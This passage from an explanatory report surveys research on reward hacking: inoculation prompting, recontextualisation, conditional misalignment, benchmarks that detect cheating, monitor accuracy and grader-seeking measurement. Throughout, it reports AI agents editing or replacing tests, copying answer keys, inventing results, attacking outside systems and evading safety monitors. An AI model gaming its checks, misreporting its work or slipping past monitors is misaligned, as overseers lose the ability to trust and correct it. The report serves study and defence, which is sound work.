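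Jose and Stastny (2026), two researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* with a publicly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. In the inoculated runs, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested whether the models would, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack without the added sentence became more misaligned. The inoculated models also learned to hack, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

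Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model with no inoculation. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them.

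Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. The model trained on them made such judgements more often after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, at least with the model and number of documents they used. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated opinion of hacking to predict what it will learn from a rewarded hack.

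### Training on honest attempts under a permissive prompt

*Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*, by Azarbal and colleagues, proposes recontextualisation, which uses one prompt to generate attempts and another to train on them. The developer collects attempts under a prompt that discourages the exploit, then trains the model on them as if it had produced them under a prompt that permits the exploit. Dubiński and colleagues describe this as teaching the model to resist misbehaviour even when its instructions allow it.

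Suppose an agent hacks the tests in 5 of 100 attempts when the prompt discourages hacking, and in 60 of 100 when the prompt allows it. Attempts that hack always pass the tests, and the other attempts pass half the time.

| Method | Hacks that earn reward | Honest attempts that earn reward | Share of rewarded attempts that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Recontextualisation | 5 | 47.5 | 10% |

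In this invented case, inoculation prompting mostly reinforces hacks and relies on the permission limiting the damage, whereas recontextualisation mostly reinforces honest work. Recontextualisation's advantage depends on the model obeying the discouraging prompt, and prohibitions become less effective as reward training continues. If the agent hacked 60 times under that prompt too, the two methods would reinforce the same share of hacks.

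Permission can also be less effective when it is added to the prompt after the attempt was generated. In one version of inoculation, MacDiarmid and colleagues took existing attempts, rewrote their prompts to permit hacking, and trained a model to imitate the attempts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this didn't prevent the misalignment from spreading, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. Permission may explain a hack only if the model produced the hack in response to it.

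### Misbehaviour that returns with certain prompts

Removing the permissive sentence before release doesn't remove what the model learned while the sentence was there. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, describes models trained to write insecure code under a prompt calling them malicious and evil. Without such a prompt, they behaved well. The prompt "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code also did so to some degree.

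Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found that the triggers can be hard to predict. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31 percent of answers when asked its name in the format used for the 90 answers. When they trained it with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so when tested without the prompt, but did so nearly every time when they put the prompt back. Telling it never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

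Tests on typical prompts can easily miss this misbehavior. Suppose one user prompt in 1,000 resembles the inoculation prompt, and the model misbehaves on 12 percent of those. It then misbehaves about once in 8,300 answers, and a test of 1,000 typical prompts has an 89 percent chance of finding nothing. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt can test close variations of it but may not think to test its opposite.

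*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did, so a developer could use it to decide which prompts to test first.

Using an invented word as the cue doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that prompts that negated the cue or replaced the invented word with English synonyms often still brought out misaligned behaviour. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

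The training data can greatly affect how often a model gives misaligned answers under an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own. DeepSeek-V3.1, which learned from another model's answers, gave misaligned answers 6.3 percent of the time when the training examples left out that model's reasoning, and 3.1 percent when they included it.

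Inoculation may have worked so well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning because the training used the model's own attempts and included its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that inoculation works better for reward hacking than for a Nazi persona because people associate reward hacking less strongly with evil. In their experiments, models learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning, so the size of the problem in Anthropic's models remains uncertain.

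### Replications with weaker effects

Permitting a hack is worthwhile only if the hack would otherwise lead to broader misbehaviour, and researchers outside Anthropic have not always found this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiments with four openly available models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but misalignment was inconsistent. In one of their most misaligned models, 65 percent of responses framed a colleague, but the rates on the other tests were 6 percent or lower.

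They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model under six prompts, ranging from encouraging hacking to forbidding it. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. On the two tests with the most misalignment, the inoculation prompts gave the worst results, the opposite of what Anthropic found. This is weak evidence against the method because each prompt had only one training run, and in a later discussion Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

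Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment to prevent. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, without describing the hacks in the prompt or in synthetic documents. Both models learned to hack frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But training had no noticeable effect on either model's results on Anthropic's six misalignment tests.

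They then tried to cause misalignment with the reverse of inoculation, adding a prompt partway through training that called reward hacking terrible and evil. Hacking decreased and then recovered, but the misalignment scores barely changed. The models' reasoning never mentioned the prohibition, so it may have had little influence on what they learned.

Both models did become misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of bad behaviour, so they aren't immune. Reward hacking may not have had the same effect because the models learned separate tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic documents in other experiments taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which they then associated with malice. Under either explanation, a strict warning during training is less dangerous than Anthropic's results suggest,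 and a permissive prompt is less useful.

### Whether the hacking stops

An inoculated model can still cheat on its tasks even if it behaves well elsewhere. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models hacked in nearly all attempts by the end of training. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal from Redwood, Anders points out that the inoculated models of MacDiarmid and colleagues also continued to hack after training. Anders adds that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with inoculation prompts, still hacks on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones.

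*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a better outcome with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the training prompt included a sentence pointing to the loophole, the models hacked in nearly 100 percent of attempts. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the hacking almost disappeared. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had not deeply internalised the habit. But the result also means they had learned to hack when a particular cue was present, which is how conditional misalignment works.

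Anders gives a reason results might differ. Because the inoculation prompt always recommends hacking, a model can earn just as much reward by ignoring the prompt and hacking every time. The model may learn to do that over a long training run, and removing the prompt would then change nothing.

Inoculation may keep a policy that always edits the tests from also lying or sabotaging other work, but the policy still won't repair the program. Permission to hack can also lead the model to do so sooner, so it gets less practice at genuine repairs. A designer therefore still needs to close the loopholes she knows about. Inoculation makes most sense as a backstop for those she hasn't found, which is how The Decoder says Anthropic uses it in training Claude.

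### Directing hacking towards a harmless motive

Anders proposes a way to limit the spread of misbehaviour and reduce hacking during use. The idea is named after a dam's spillway, which safely carries away excess water. Before reinforcement learning, developers would train the model to want a high score on its current task and to regard this desire as acceptable. If a flawed grader then rewards a hack, training should strengthen that desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power.

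When people use the model, the developers would tell it that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. In the repair example, editing the tests scores 1.00 and a full repair scores 0.90, so a model that seeks a high score has a reason to edit the tests. If it believes every attempt will score 1.00, it no longer has that reason. Anders hopes the model's other motives, such as helping the user, would then determine what it does.

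Anders compares this to a student who wants good grades for their own sake. Once certain of top marks, the student has no reason to cheat, but may have no reason to work hard either. The model could similarly stop retrying hard problems. Developers could restore the incentive by making the score depend on the model's work again, but this might bring back the hacking.

The plan depends on the model believing what its developers say about its score. It also requires helpful motives to survive training, and Anders acknowledges that the wish for a high score might displace them. And the plan wouldn't stop hacks that have become automatic. An agent that ends every difficult program early out of habit would keep doing so even if it had nothing to gain.

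Redwood was still running its first experiments when Anders published the proposal. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that the proposal is more likely to link reward hacking to a harmless motive than to break its existing link with misalignment. In their work, synthetic documents, one of the methods Anders suggests for instilling the motive, linked reward hacking to a new trait but did not break the existing link. A model that acquires a harmless wish for high scores might therefore keep that link as well.

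## Testing whether the exclusion held

A rising reward can't show that an exclusion has worked, because successful cheating raises the reward too. The designer needs other evidence. She can score the finished work with tests the agent never saw, set tasks the agent can pass only by cheating, leave shortcuts available and see whether the agent takes them, or read the record of what the agent did.

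### A visible score and a hidden one

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest was a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) and the largest an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, each of which covers one feature. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test makes one query that needs all three. The specification already requires these combinations. The measure is

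Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the model used, but the pass rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap. One agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

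The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program, which is what a designer most needs to know. Both cheating and honest mistakes can widen it. Suppose an honest but careless programmer writes features that each work 95 percent of the time. A hidden test that combines four of them passes only 0.95⁴ = 81 percent of the time, a gap of 14 points without any cheating. If each feature works 99 percent of the time, the gap is 3 points. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, and honest mistakes may be a large part of the reason.

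*EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025) found hidden tests less useful on much shorter programming problems, where it compared them with a language-model judge and a detector for edited test files. The judge did very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests probably matter more on large projects, where features can interact in more ways and nobody can read all the code.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

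A designer can distinguish cheating from carelessness by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradicted the task description. The "one-off" version changed a test's expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version included two tests with different expected answers, such as 4 and 5, for the same input. Agents were instructed to follow the description over the tests and to leave the tests unchanged, so an agent that passed must have violated the instructions.

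GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks built from repairs to real software projects, and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained one-off problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others obeyed the ban on editing and found subtler methods, such as writing a program that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

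These figures describe an agent with no honest way to succeed, so they don't predict how often it cheats on ordinary work. They also depend on whether the agent can hand off a task or retry it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents hand a faulty task to a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised cheating on the conflicting repairs from 33 to 38 percent and the pass rate on the original ones from 80 to 83 percent. A designer should therefore test an agent with the same options to retry and hand off tasks that it will have in use.

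A low pass rate can also mislead, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails doesn't pass. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models may still have been trying. Hiding the tests also lowered their scores on the original problems.

### Shortcuts within reach

Many real tasks have both an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman, tested 13 models on tasks that offer both. One program recomputes the correct answer where the agent can't reach it. A separate program searches the log of the agent's actions for cheating, so a run can count as both correct and dishonest.

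In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 came across a folder containing the grader's list of answers and copied it in two steps. Without the folder, the same model searched the log. Thaman also joined tasks into chains of two to seven, where each task depended on the previous one's results. The most common cheat in these chains was to invent an intermediate result instead of doing the work to get it.

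Cheating rates ran from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model but was then trained mainly on examples to imitate, and it cheated in 0.6 percent of cases. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, though it does rule out the architecture and the pretraining text.

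Such rates come from small samples. Each model faced 40 separate tasks and, by a count of the chains, another 140 tasks within chains. The two DeepSeek rates would be consistent with 1 and 25 cheats in 180 tasks. An agent that cheats on 1 percent of tasks has a 16 percent chance of getting through 180 without cheating, so a score of zero does not rule out occasional cheating.

Thaman then closed off the shortcuts. Cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 88 percent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before, so they evidently hadn't needed the shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a case where performance did fall. Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions, and when it blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15 percent, because part of the earlier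 score had come from looking things up. Closing a suspected route and running the test again is an easy check, as long as honest work doesn't need the same route.

Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution. Testing an agent on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often it will cheat on hard ones.

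These tests catch only the cheats their rules describe. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method of Roth and colleagues' puzzles to realistic command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about the planted exploits. This tests whether an instruction also prevents exploits it doesn't mention.

### Reading what the agent did

A person or another model can also read the transcript, which records the agent's commands and often its reasoning. Of these tests, only this one can find a cheat nobody anticipated. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of the cheating runs contained an explicit justification, which often sounded reasonable. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model, noticed that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up results. It described this as "prioritizing producing a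 valid submission given time constraints", so a reader looking only for admissions of cheating would miss it.

Asking a model whether it would exploit flaws in its reward is no substitute for testing its behavior. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code even though they knew what the user wanted and disavowed such strategies when asked.

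Reading thousands of transcripts requires an automated monitor, and monitors miss a good deal. Those that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent of those in real software projects. A designer can correct for this if she has measured the monitor on examples whose answers she knows. Suppose it catches half of all cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs, and it flags 60 runs out of 1,000. If x is the true share of cheats, then

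0.5x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.06

and x is 0.083. There were probably about 83 cheats, and the monitor caught about 42 of them. The correction fails if the agent has learned to disguise its cheats, because the monitor then catches fewer than it did on the examples. OpenAI warned in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors of written reasoning, although its evidence came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to do so.

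Reading the finished work can also reveal cheating that tests miss. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined attempts at GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing software faster. About 30 percent of the attempts were hacks, such as programs that deleted features to save time. More than half of these hacks, or 18 percent of all attempts, passed the correctness tests.

### Rates in December 2026

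The most recent comparison of many models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

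| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so one cheat is 0.8 percent. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the ranking among the best models is unreliable, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also counts more behaviors as cheating than *ImpossibleBench* does. In one scenario, for example, an agent had to free space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

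All these rates describe agents working alone, and they may change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". On a new problem with no record to copy from, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record. A designer who plans to run agents in teams should therefore test them in teams and keep rejected cheats out of the shared record.

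### Whether more capable models cheat more

In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps. In September 2026, Rogero judged the evidence mixed. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies count. In the invented example below, two models are equally willing to cheat when they get stuck, but one is better at both programming and cheating.

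| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck on an ordinary task | 60% | 20% |
| Tries to cheat when stuck | 30% | 30% |
| Succeeds when it tries to cheat | 40% | 90% |
| Successful cheats on ordinary tasks | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Successful cheats on impossible tasks | 12% | 27% |

The stronger model looks better on ordinary tasks because it seldom gets stuck, but much worse on impossible tasks, where both models always get stuck. *SpecBench* counts careless work as hacking, which favours stronger models further.

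Training affects how often a model cheats at least as much as ability does. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model but cheat at very different rates. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. So a developer can't assume that the next model will cheat more or less than the current one, and has to test each new model.

### Whether the model works for the grader

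An agent may pass all of these tests because it aims to do the task well, or because it has inferred what the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Alex Turner argued that training with reward need not produce a system that pursues reward, and researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research have since found a way to measure whether a system does so.

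In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes too. They instil the belief by training the model on synthetic documents that treat an invented fact as true. If they put the belief in the prompt, a capable model may suspect a test and act accordingly.

Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why a single belief isn't enough. Python programmers can write a repeated operation as a loop or in a compact form called a list comprehension. If a model reads that graders reward comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be courting the grader. But it may have concluded that users like them too, or the documents may simply have brought comprehensions to mind. So the researchers train two copies.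 One learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both preferences, positive for one that follows the grader's, and negative for one that follows the user's. Effects that push both copies the same way cancel out.

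They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. One copy of the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
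|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's honesty depended on its belief about the grader, so a developer who saw only the late version that broke its promise 9 percent of the time would mistake it for a fairly honest model. The grader's influence on coding style also tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

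To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the authority each copy was trained to flatter. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5.

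Transcripts would have been less informative. On tests aimed at this behaviour, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent, so they sometimes did this without mentioning the grader.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader, at least on these tasks. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training. The upward trend also varied across tasks. The method requires retraining the model, which most people who buy access to a model can't do.

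### A model that passed the ordinary tests

In August 2026, Anthropic described what can happen when rewarded cheating goes unchecked. It trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments from its real training that it knew were hackable. The researchers called the model Hacker-Opus and intended it as a plausible example of what a training run could produce without their usual efforts to prevent hacking.

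Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on its training tasks, and the cheating extended well beyond them. In simulated security tests, including one based on the July attack on Hugging Face, it left its permitted area and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one case, it did so after describing the target as real. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and try to evade safety monitoring. Its reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score.

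Yet Hacker-Opus looked well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader or in which misconduct earned nothing. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests are designed to catch a model that misbehaves because of a lasting aim of its own, but Hacker-Opus misbehaved when there was a score to gain. An alignment test therefore needs some cases with a visible grader and a score that only misconduct can reach. The lack of such cases might also help explain why Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment in models that hacked frequently, if misconduct earned nothing in the tests they used.

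Anthropic's researchers cautiously conclude that rewarded hacking is a plausible contributor to the recent security incidents. The attacks took place in simulations, and the starting model had also had less reinforcement learning, so comparison with it alone can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training. The researchers recommend searching training environments for loopholes, monitoring transcripts during training, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from hacks that these checks miss.

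### Signs that an objective needs revising

A designer should go back to the reward, or to the exclusions attached to it, if she sees any of the following:

- The visible score rises while the hidden score stalls, or the gap between them widens on larger tasks.
- The agent passes a task that it couldn't have passed honestly.
- The score drops when she closes a route that honest work doesn't need.
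- Cheating becomes more common when tasks get harder, when the agent has more retries, or when it can see other agents' work.
- A monitor raises fewer flags, but hidden scores and human reviews of the work don't improve.
- The agent responds to a closed route by finding another with the same effect, as the Qwen team's coding agent did.
- Copies of the model with opposite beliefs about the grader differ in their honesty or their respect for limits.
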